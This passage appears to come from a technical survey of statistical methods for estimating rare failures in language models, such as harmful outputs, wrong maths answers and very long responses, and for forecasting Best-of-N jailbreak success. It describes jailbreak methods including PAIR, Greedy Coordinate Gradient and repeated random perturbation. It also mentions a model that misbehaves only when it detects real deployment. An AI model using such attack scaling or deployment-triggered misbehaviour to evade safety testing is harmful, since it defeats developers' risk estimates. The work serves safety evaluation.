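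The second task ran Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Each method used five seeds and 1,024 samples per run, and the reference probability came from 10,000 direct samples. The table gives means and standard deviations for three categories of request. Its last column uses the reference probability to calculate the standard deviation that direct sampling would have with 1,024 outputs.

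| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | Direct sampling, expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% ± 0.54 | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% ± 0.42 | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

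Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference in all three categories. It also took less time than the other two methods because it had no proposal to train. But these events are not very rare, with probabilities between 0.0025 and 0.038. A tester would expect 1,024 direct samples to include about 27 successes for disinformation, 39 for hate and harassment, and 3 for illegal goods. In the first two categories, direct sampling should be at least as precise as Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble's spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, the rarest category, and five runs are too few to measure a spread well.

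The competing methods may also have performed worse than they could have. For disinformation, only 2.34% of the samples from Angell and colleagues' method were harmful, slightly less than with direct sampling. In their own study, which used the same model and benchmark, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The requests in the two studies differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the proposal was poorly tuned for this comparison.

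Twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated the risk for hate and harassment by almost a factor of five, yet its estimates from five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points. As in the earlier example of harmful code, an unbiased method can give consistent estimates that are all too low, so agreement between five runs is poor evidence that an estimate is right.

### When the definition of harm widens

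A developer may decide after a test that the judge should have counted more outputs as harmful. With Weighted Ensemble, the tester can apply the new definition to the saved outputs and add up the weights again. The new estimate is also unbiased, because the deployed model wrote all the text and the weights do not depend on the judge's final verdict.

Liu and colleagues tested this with TinyStories-33M and a prompt about a rhinoceros. They first ran each method to target stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then used the same samples to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3. The figures are per million stories.

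| Method | Score of at least 5 | Score of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (reference) | 43.9 | 289 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 47.2 | 113 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 45.3 | 121 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 42.3 | 285 |

All the methods gave estimates close to the reference for the original event. For the wider event, the two methods with a proposal missed about 60% of the probability, because their proposals concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that the wider event also includes. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal proposal for the original event can never produce the newly included outputs. A real proposal usually can, but it could take a very large number of samples to produce them in the right proportions.

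The tester changed the definition only mildly, by lowering the threshold on the same score. A new category of harm would be a harder test, such as financial fraud when the score was designed for violence. Weighted Ensemble would remain unbiased, but bins based on the old score would not have picked out the relevant partial outputs for copying. The method might even have dropped many of them, making the estimate noisier than one from direct sampling.

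## Estimating rare failures over a distribution of prompts

The last two sections covered how to estimate the risk of one fixed query, where only the answer is random. A developer also needs to know how often a failure will occur across many prompts. Here the prompt is random, and researchers often use greedy decoding, so each prompt always gets the same answer. The query risk p(x) is then either 0 or 1, and the average risk μ is the share of prompts that trigger the failure.

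Wu and Hilton carried out the first systematic study of this problem in language models, in October 2024. They estimated the probability that a particular token comes next after a random prompt, in a setting simple enough to have known answers. They used three transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long and came in eight kinds, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words, or pieces of Python code ending in a colon. Each random token was drawn independently, so anyone can calculate the exact probability of any prompt.

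To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. For each model and kind of prompt, they then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities from roughly 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling would produce less than one success on average, even for the most common target tokens.

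### Searching for prompts that trigger the token

Two of the four methods are importance samplers whose proposal is a distribution over prompts, so each weight is a ratio of prompt probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws every token of the prompt independently, but changes how common each one is. It uses gradients, which estimate how much the target's logit would rise if a certain token stood at a certain position. Averaging the gradients over a batch of prompts gives a score sᵢ(x) for token x at position i. The proposal then draws that token with a probability proportional to

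pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T)

where pᵢ(x) is the token's original probability and T controls the strength of the shift. At T = 1, a token that scores 2 points more than another becomes about 7.4 times more common relative to it. The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS refines them together over 256 batches of 256 prompts.

Because ITGIS treats the effect of each token separately, it can miss combinations. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favours the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead, using the target's actual logit. Its proposal is proportional to

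P(prompt) × e^(target logit/T)

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible prompts, much as Dorman and colleagues did with finished outputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted the token-replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for strings of odd characters that jailbreak a model. They point out that any method of searching for attacks can be turned into an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights.

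### Extrapolating from activations

Both samplers estimate zero if they never find a prompt that triggers the token. The other two methods don't need such a prompt, because they run the model on ordinary random prompts and use its activations or logits to estimate how often more extreme values would occur.

The simpler of the two, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt and fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap falls six standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Real gaps may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, and Wu and Hilton included GLD mainly as a baseline.

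Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations on each prompt into two parts, a and b, and assumes that the parts are independent. Any a could then have occurred with any b, so n prompts provide n² combinations. Here is a simplified example with five prompts, in which the model outputs the target token if a + b is at least 10:

| Prompt | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
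| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

None of the prompts reaches 10, so direct sampling would estimate zero. One of the 25 combinations does, the 6 from prompt 1 with the 5 from prompt 2, so QLD estimates the probability as 1/25, or 4%. With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities near one in a billion.

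In the real models, the final activations are a list of 512 numbers. The part a is the position along one direction in that space, and b is everything else. Recombining helps most when the two parts contribute equally to the event. In an idealised case where they do, and both follow bell curves, QLD needs about 1/√p prompts instead of 1/p, which is 10,000 instead of 100 million when p is one in 100 million. Recombining produces no new values of a, so if the event depended on a alone, QLD would have no advantage over direct sampling.

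The independence assumption can bias the estimate. If a large a never occurred with a large b, the true probability in the example could be zero, but QLD would still estimate 4%. Wu and Hilton rescale the activations so that a and b are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly at the extremes. When they gave QLD many more prompts, its accuracy levelled off and stayed below that of the importance samplers.

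### Importance sampling came first, with help

The table shows each method's average error over the eight kinds of prompt. A perfect method would score zero, and the measure penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would score 1.48, and one 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high would score 2.62. The first row represents direct sampling, which would nearly always estimate zero.

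| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But the ranking also depended on the prompts. On the four-layer model, MHIS had an error of 0.55 on prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", compared with 2.30 for ITGIS, while ITGIS did better on Spanish words.

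These errors are lower than a tester could expect in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester with a new model would not know those probabilities.

Although importance sampling outperformed the activation methods, Wu and Hilton still want better activation methods. An importance sampler has to find prompts that cause the failure, and sometimes that is practically impossible. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled 256-bit number that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. No search will find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash, about 1 in 2^256. A model that misbehaves only when it detects a sign of real use could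 pose a similar problem if the sign is hard to guess.

Their other reason is that a developer can train a model to lower an estimate that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an activation method's estimate might reduce the probability of failures that no search has found.

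### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applies multilevel splitting to activations. The method is called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Splitting needs to make small random changes to its samples, which is awkward with text but easy with activations, because they are lists of numbers.

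The method scores an activation by subtracting the highest other logit from the target's logit, so the event occurs when the score is zero or more. It starts with 2,000 activations from real, randomly sampled prompts. At each level it keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels, because 0.4^23 is roughly 0.7 in a billion.

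The random steps also need to keep the activations realistic, or the sampler could reach values that no prompt would produce. GA-AMLS therefore fits a probability distribution, called a prior, to about 65,000 activations from real prompts, and the steps tend to stay where this prior is high. The default prior treats the 512 rescaled numbers as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails.

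The prior can bias the estimate because the method measures the event's probability under the prior, but the tester wants its probability under real activations. The prior may closely match the real distribution for typical activations but differ from it by orders of magnitude in the tail, where there are few or no data to fit. Parulekar and Liu tested this on the two-layer model with 12 target tokens and hexadecimal prompts. With a bell-curve prior, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the default prior, which has heavier tails, only one estimate was that low, and with even heavier tails, none were. The choice of prior made much less difference for English words and Python code.

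A tester can tune the tails on tokens common enough for direct sampling, as Parulekar and Liu did, but then has to assume that the same tails suit much rarer tokens. The independence assumption also matters, since a prior that let all the numbers become extreme together removed the one bad estimate the default had produced. Even a good prior may give some probability to activations that no text can cause.

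Repeating the estimate does not reveal this bias. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times per token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in its errors. Nearly all the rest came from differences between tokens.

They also compared the methods without adjusting the estimates to fit the known answers, and the ranking changed completely. Under a score that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the average loss on the one-layer model was 17 for GA-AMLS, 67 for QLD, 225 for ITGIS and 456 for MHIS. The two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, did badly because they often found no prompt that triggered the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. GA-AMLS also beat QLD on the four-layer model, with an average loss of 28 compared with 47, but was only slightly ahead on the two-layer model. Its advantage came mainly from the rarest tokens. For tokens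 more common than about one in two million, QLD did better on the two larger models.

QLD tends to overestimate, and it scored much better than GA-AMLS when underestimates were penalised more heavily. The choice between them therefore depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse, which a later section on scoring rules covers. GA-AMLS is also 300 to 400 times slower than QLD per token.

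### Learning where failures cluster

A jailbreak involves a whole answer, often a long one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gets a grade-school maths problem wrong. "Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for being right 99.999% of the time. The problems come from nine templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and each template has about 100,000 versions. The model answers each problem several times and fails if its most common answer is wrong.

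Some failures cluster on a few values. On a template about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when one fraction in the problem was 2/7, although the model handled most other fractions well. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio had one part water. The model often converted units, treating a cup as 16 teaspoons, even though the problem did not ask for a conversion.

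Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find these clusters. They first sample all versions of a template with equal probability and note which values appear in the problems the model gets wrong. They then make those values somewhat more common and repeat this ten times. This gives them a proposal distribution for importance sampling, using only the model's answers.

The proposal also includes the original distribution, which supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws. With a 10% share, the proposal draws every problem at least a tenth as often as the original distribution does, so no weight can exceed 10. If the search misses a type of failure entirely, the method needs at most about ten times as many draws as direct sampling. Mixing two models at every token gives much weaker protection, because the largest possible weight grows with the length of the answer.

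The table shows how many times more problems direct sampling needed than the method to reach an equally narrow 99% confidence interval. The method used a 10% share of the original distribution. The vote was over 16 answers for Gemini and Qwen and 24 for gpt-oss-20b.

| Model | Template | Failure rate | Reduction in problems sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156-fold |
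| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish and remoras | 0.061% | 16-fold |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling balls | 0.034% | 4.5-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popping popcorn | 2.6% | None |

The saving depends on how tightly failures cluster as well as how rare they are. On the harvest template, nearly all of Gemini's failures came when it had to multiply 35 by 43, which appears in one of every 540 versions. The failure rate of 0.095% implies that it got about half of those versions wrong, so a proposal that concentrates on them produces failures often. On the popcorn template, failures were spread across many values, so the method had little to learn.

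These savings are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the best results among those whose intervals contained the reference value about 99% of the time. A tester without a reference value could not make that selection. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate.

Despite its title, the paper's smallest estimated failure rate was 0.017%, which falls short of four nines. It reaches five nines only as an upper bound, since no failures in a million draws gives a binomial interval from zero to 0.00053%. Those draws reused a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh tests would. The method also learns nothing until a sample fails. For a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts, it would begin as direct sampling and probably stay that way.

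### From random numbers to prompts

Splitting can make progress before the first failure if some outputs are closer to failure than others. RARETRAP, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the severity of each response to guide its search. It only needs to send prompts and read responses, so it works on commercial models.

RARETRAP creates a prompt by drawing 200 numbers from a normal distribution and transforming them differently for each of the prompt's 40 positions. Each transformation gives a point in the embedding space of a small open model, where every token has its own location, and RARETRAP picks the token nearest to that point. The prompts are mostly nonsense, but their distribution is precisely defined, and small changes to the 200 numbers usually change only some of the tokens.

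The main run starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most severe responses, and makes small changes to their numbers to create 900 new prompts for the next level. In a run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, severity was the length of the response. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.000335. The run used 3,700 prompts, and sampling that many directly would produce about one success on average.

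Eshra and colleagues measured very long responses, and responses that repeat themselves almost completely. These waste computing power, but they are not jailbreaks. The study covers ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only. Here are some of the estimated probabilities of a response of at least 20,000 tokens, using Qwen3-0.6B to create the prompts:

| Model | Probability | Prompts needed |
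|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.000335 | 3,700 |

Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts. The figures for commercial models also depend on the systems around them. A safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nearly all the GPT-5.4 responses that reached the limit contained only hidden reasoning.

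The estimated probability of failure can depend heavily on which model creates the prompts. Nemotron Nano's estimate rose from 0.0093 to 0.545 when the tokens came from its own embedding space. Both figures can be correct because they refer to different prompt distributions. Eshra and colleagues stress that neither is an estimate for deployment.

In each of four test cases, RARETRAP's average estimate over five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover, and it warns that ties in the severity score can bias the estimate. Ties would be a much bigger problem for jailbreaks, since most judges give nearly all refusals the same score.

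### Estimating jailbreaks through a surrogate event

SCARCE, from June 2026, addresses both jailbreaks and the lack of a smooth score. Wang and colleagues compute a score from the internal activations of the judge, Llama Guard 3, an open model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. They reduce the activations on each response to 64 numbers and score the response by its position along the direction in which these numbers vary most. Refusals therefore get different scores even when the judge classifies them all as safe.

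The score does not match the judge's verdicts perfectly, so splitting estimates the probability of a surrogate event, which is a score above some cut-off. A calibration step then converts this into the probability of a jailbreak. Let A be the surrogate event and J a jailbreak. The precision is the share of A that are jailbreaks, and the recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in A. By Bayes' rule,

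P(J) = P(A) × precision / recall

Suppose 3 in 100,000 responses score above the cut-off, 90% of those responses are jailbreaks, and these jailbreaks make up 25% of all jailbreaks. The jailbreak probability is then 0.00003 × 0.9/0.25, or about 11 in 100,000.

The precision has to be measured on labelled data with the same proportion of jailbreaks as the traffic. Suppose 25% of jailbreaks and one in 10,000 harmless responses score above the cut-off. If 10% of responses are jailbreaks, more than 99% of those above the cut-off are jailbreaks. If only one response in 10,000 is a jailbreak, that falls to about 20%. Using the 99% figure in the second case would make the estimate about five times too high.

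In the jailbreak experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PAIR, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's answers. They collected 20 turns for each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. A response counted as a jailbreak if Llama Guard gave it a probability above 0.8 of being unsafe. They then multiplied the attack success rate by an assumed attacker share between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

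The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the references came from a limited sample, and their intervals extended about 28% on either side. Independent estimates would rarely match such uncertain values so closely, so the match probably arises because the calibration and the references share labelled data. Wang and colleagues describe it as agreement within the uncertainty of the references, not recovery of the true probability.

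PAIR's attacks also succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so the final probabilities were small only because the assumed share of attackers was small. A tester could measure a 10% success rate to within about 10% of its true value by directly sampling 900 attacks, then multiply by the same share. Wang and colleagues calculated their reference values in much the same way. The experiment therefore does not show that SCARCE can estimate the success rate of an attack that almost always fails.

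The calibration needed new labels when the attack changed. On prompts in the style of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the calibration from PAIR gave an error of about 42%. After Wang and colleagues recalibrated with labelled examples of the new attack, the error fell to 2.9%.

SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits only how much it overestimates the probability. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, there is at least a 95% chance that the overall estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 0.0001 would then imply, with the same confidence, a true probability of at least 0.000005. To show that a model is safe, a developer would need an upper limit on the risk, which the guarantee does not provide.

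### What realistic attacks would require

The methods with the best-tested accuracy at very low probabilities use the least realistic prompts and events:

| Method | Access needed | Event | Prompt distribution | Smallest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Logits and gradients | One chosen token | Independent random tokens | About 1 in a billion |
| QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS | Activations or logits | One chosen token | Independent random tokens | About 1 in a billion |
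| Kim and colleagues' method | Answers | Wrong majority answer in maths | All versions of a template, equally likely | 0.00017 |
| RARETRAP | Responses | Very long or repetitive response | Random numbers turned into tokens | Four cases, none below about 0.0002 |
| SCARCE | Responses and the judge's activations | Response that the judge calls unsafe | PAIR attacks times an assumed share | About 0.00005, against an uncertain reference |

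At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four successes, so the "true" value has a relative error of about 48%.

To use ITGIS or MHIS on realistic attacks, the tester would first need a distribution of coherent requests. Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of another language model, which could be an attack generator. The tester could calculate the importance weights from its token probabilities. ITGIS would need a new design because it requires independent tokens. MHIS could still work in principle, but its random walk might move very slowly, because changing one word at random usually produces text that the generator would almost never write. The event would also have to cover a full answer. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model's verdict can formally define such an event, but the samplers would then need something other than a single token's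 logit to guide them.

QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS define the event by the model's activations at a single point. A harmful answer unfolds over hundreds of tokens, so a tester would need a measurement at the end of the prompt that reliably predicts what the model will write. Both that measurement and the assumption of independence or the fitted prior would have to stay accurate on prompts more extreme than any in the sample. Nobody has shown that either does in a large model.

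Kim and colleagues' method would suit attacks built from interchangeable parts, such as a harmful request, a fictional setting, a language and an encoding. It would work if successes clustered on particular choices, such as one language combined with one setting, and if the first rounds found at least a few successes. It might be the easiest of these methods to try on a commercial model, since it needs no access to the model's internals and limits the error from missing a cluster.

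To use RARETRAP, the tester would have to replace nonsense prompts with a mapping from random numbers to plausible attacks, in which nearby numbers produce attacks of similar strength. The judge would also have to give a score that separates firm refusals from those close to complying. SCARCE offers one way to get such a score, but its calibration needs labelled jailbreaks from the attack being tested. Direct sampling would rarely find any if that attack almost always fails. The tester could take them from an easier attack, but would then have to assume that the calibration carries over, and it did not carry over between PAIR and Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

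## Forecasting success over many repeated attempts

An attacker with one harmful goal may send the same request thousands of times. A Best-of-N attack makes a small random change to the request on each attempt and stops at the first harmful answer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 78% of the requests. Repeating this for every new model and attack is expensive, so a tester would like to make about 100 attempts per request and forecast the results of further attempts.

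Let p be the probability that one attempt on a given request succeeds, averaged over the random changes. ASR@N, the attack success rate after N attempts, is roughly the share of requests with p above 1/N. After 100 attempts per request, the tester can roughly estimate how many requests have p above 1 in 100. The success rate at 10,000 attempts also depends on how many requests have p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and most of those will have produced no successes in the test.

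### Why an unbroken request should not count as zero risk

The simplest forecast divides each request's successes by its attempts and puts the result into the formula for the probability of at least one success. If 100 attempts all fail, the estimated risk is zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of further attempts. But if the true risk is one in 500 per attempt, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts all fail and an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts produces a harmful answer.

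A request with at least one success in 100 attempts has an estimated risk of at least 1% per attempt, which makes success within 1,000 attempts almost certain. The simple forecast of the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts is therefore nearly the same as the share already broken after 100, as if the attack would break no more requests.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve instead. In December 2024 they reported that the success rate roughly followed a power law:

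−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

They fitted a and b to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the rate at 10,000. The average error on text was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. They traced part of this to how they smoothed the data, which was to resample the recorded attempts many times. A request with no recorded success could not succeed in any resample.

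Resampling can also produce an unreliable confidence interval. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated tests with 100 requests and 100 attempts per request. Their 95% bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the results, contained the true success rate in only 4% of the tests. Resampling can remove a request's only success but cannot add one to a request that had none.

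### The Beta law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how risk varies between requests instead of estimating each request separately. Their method, SABER, assumes that the risks follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average risk is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, the density rises steeply as the risk approaches zero, so many requests have a very low risk.

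The success rate follows from what happens to the unbroken requests. High-risk requests tend to break early, so those that remain are safer on average. After j failed attempts, the risks of the remaining requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + j. The next attempt on one of them therefore succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). Multiplying the probabilities of failure gives the share still unbroken after N attempts:

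1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

When j is large, each attempt breaks a fraction of about α/j of the remaining requests. These fractions add up to roughly α log N, so the unbroken share falls as a power of N:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

The constant C is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α). This factor is 0.1 if α is 1 but 0.71 if α is 0.15, so a small α means the success rate grows slowly. One sentence in the paper states this relationship backwards, but the formula is clear. An attack that starts out weaker can overtake a stronger one if its α is higher. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds machine-generated suffixes was ahead of random text changes on the first attempt but behind by the fifteenth. The fitted α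 was 0.16 for the suffixes and 0.37 for the random changes.

The law holds only if each attempt on a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts, so it does not apply to an attacker who learns from refusals.

### Fitting and anchoring

To estimate α and β, SABER uses the number of successes k in n attempts on each request. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of k successes is

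(n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed counts for all the requests most likely. A request with no successes counts as evidence of a low risk, but not of zero risk.

The tester has also measured the success rate at n attempts. Dividing the power law at N by the power law at n cancels C and gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored formula:

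ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

They found this version the most accurate in most cases. It needs only α and the measured rate, and its forecast starts at that rate even if the Beta distribution fits imperfectly.

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.3. Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests still unbroken. That share falls from 40% to 20% at 1,000 attempts and 10% at 10,000, so the forecast success rates are 80% and 90%. The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. For 95%, it is about 100,000, because the unbroken share must halve once more.

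### The test on 159 requests

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They ran all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. The attacks were random text changes, generated suffixes, and a trained model that rewrites the request. One judge was a fine-tuned classifier and the other was GPT-4.1-mini with grading instructions. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random and used them to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, repeating this five times.

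SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. These are five of the combinations:

| Attack | Model | Judge | Measured at 1,000 | Simple forecast | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random text changes | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Generated suffixes | GPT-4.1-mini | Classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
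| Generated suffixes | Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten requests | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

The first row shows SABER's largest error, about six points. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low, so it still underpredicts, though less than the simple method does. Feng and colleagues also used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many attempts would be needed to break 95% of requests. In the three combinations they report, the forecasts were within 20% of the true number.

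These results strongly support a tenfold forecast for attacks that usually succeed, but they provide much less evidence about attacks that rarely succeed, because the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72% in every combination.

For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more requests can be better than repeating each one many times. In a calculation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. But 10 attempts give very little information about risks below one in 10, so this plan relies more on the Beta assumption.

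Feng and colleagues checked that assumption by comparing the observed success counts with those the fitted distribution would produce. Nine of the 12 combinations passed at the 5% level. The researchers suggest the other three failed because they had too many requests with risks near zero or one.

### When some requests never break

Under the Beta law, the success rate approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for requests that the attack can never break. If these make up a share z of the total, then

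ASR@N ≈ (1 − z) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

where C and α now describe only the breakable requests. If z is 20%, the rate cannot pass 80%. A risk of exactly zero is implausible for a bare model sampled at temperature 1, but a fixed filter might block some requests every time. A request with a risk of one in a trillion would also look unbreakable in any practical test.

The table compares two models. In one, the success rates of all requests follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 5.3. In the other, a fifth of requests are unbreakable and the success rates of the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.53 and β = 8.1. The tester needs to know which model applies, but 100 attempts barely distinguish them.

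| Attempts per request | Success rate if all requests are breakable | Success rate if a fifth are unbreakable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% |
| 50 | 51% | 52% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 78% |

Up to 100 attempts, the expected success rate differs by less than one percentage point depending on whether all requests are breakable or a fifth are not. This difference is too small to detect with 159 requests, because the standard error of the 60% figure is about four points. Counting the successes for each request hardly helps. We would expect about 18 requests to succeed exactly once in 100 attempts if all are breakable and 16 if a fifth are not, but this number typically varies by about four by chance.

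Some researchers use curves that level off. For example, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a saturating exponential to relate success to the attacker's computing resources.

### A two-peaked distribution

A "zero-inflated" Beta distribution, which allows for unbreakable requests, may still fit poorly. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues fitted one to the results of 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, using three open models protected by a published defence.

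| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted value at 100 | Forecast at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was lower than the rate Zhang and colleagues had already measured at 100. They explain that the distribution of risk across requests had two peaks, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded only rarely. A single Beta distribution could not describe both groups, even with a separate share of requests that never succeed. They drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

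Part of the misfit may come from estimating the parameters with the method of moments, which matches averages such as the mean risk and the mean squared risk. High-risk requests dominate these averages, but a long forecast depends on the low-risk ones. Fitting the parameters by likelihood, as SABER does, might have worked better.

The anchored formula would have hidden this problem, because it always matches the measured rate at n. A tester who uses it should also check whether the fitted distribution gives the right rates at 10, 30 and 100 attempts without anchoring.

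### The log-normal alternative

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that no fixed exponent is right, using a model from physics in which a trapped particle must cross a barrier to escape. A request with barrier E has a risk of e^(−E), and the barriers approximately follow a bell curve across requests. The risks are therefore approximately log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

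N attempts at a request will probably all fail if its barrier is well above log N. As N grows, log N moves further into the upper tail of the bell curve, where the share of higher barriers shrinks ever faster. The exponent therefore rises slowly with N, whereas under the Beta law it approaches α. A log-normal distribution that gives 28% success after 10 attempts and 60% after 100, as in the worked example, would give about 87% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. It would also give about 10% on the first attempt, compared with 5% for the Beta distribution, so a test might distinguish the two.

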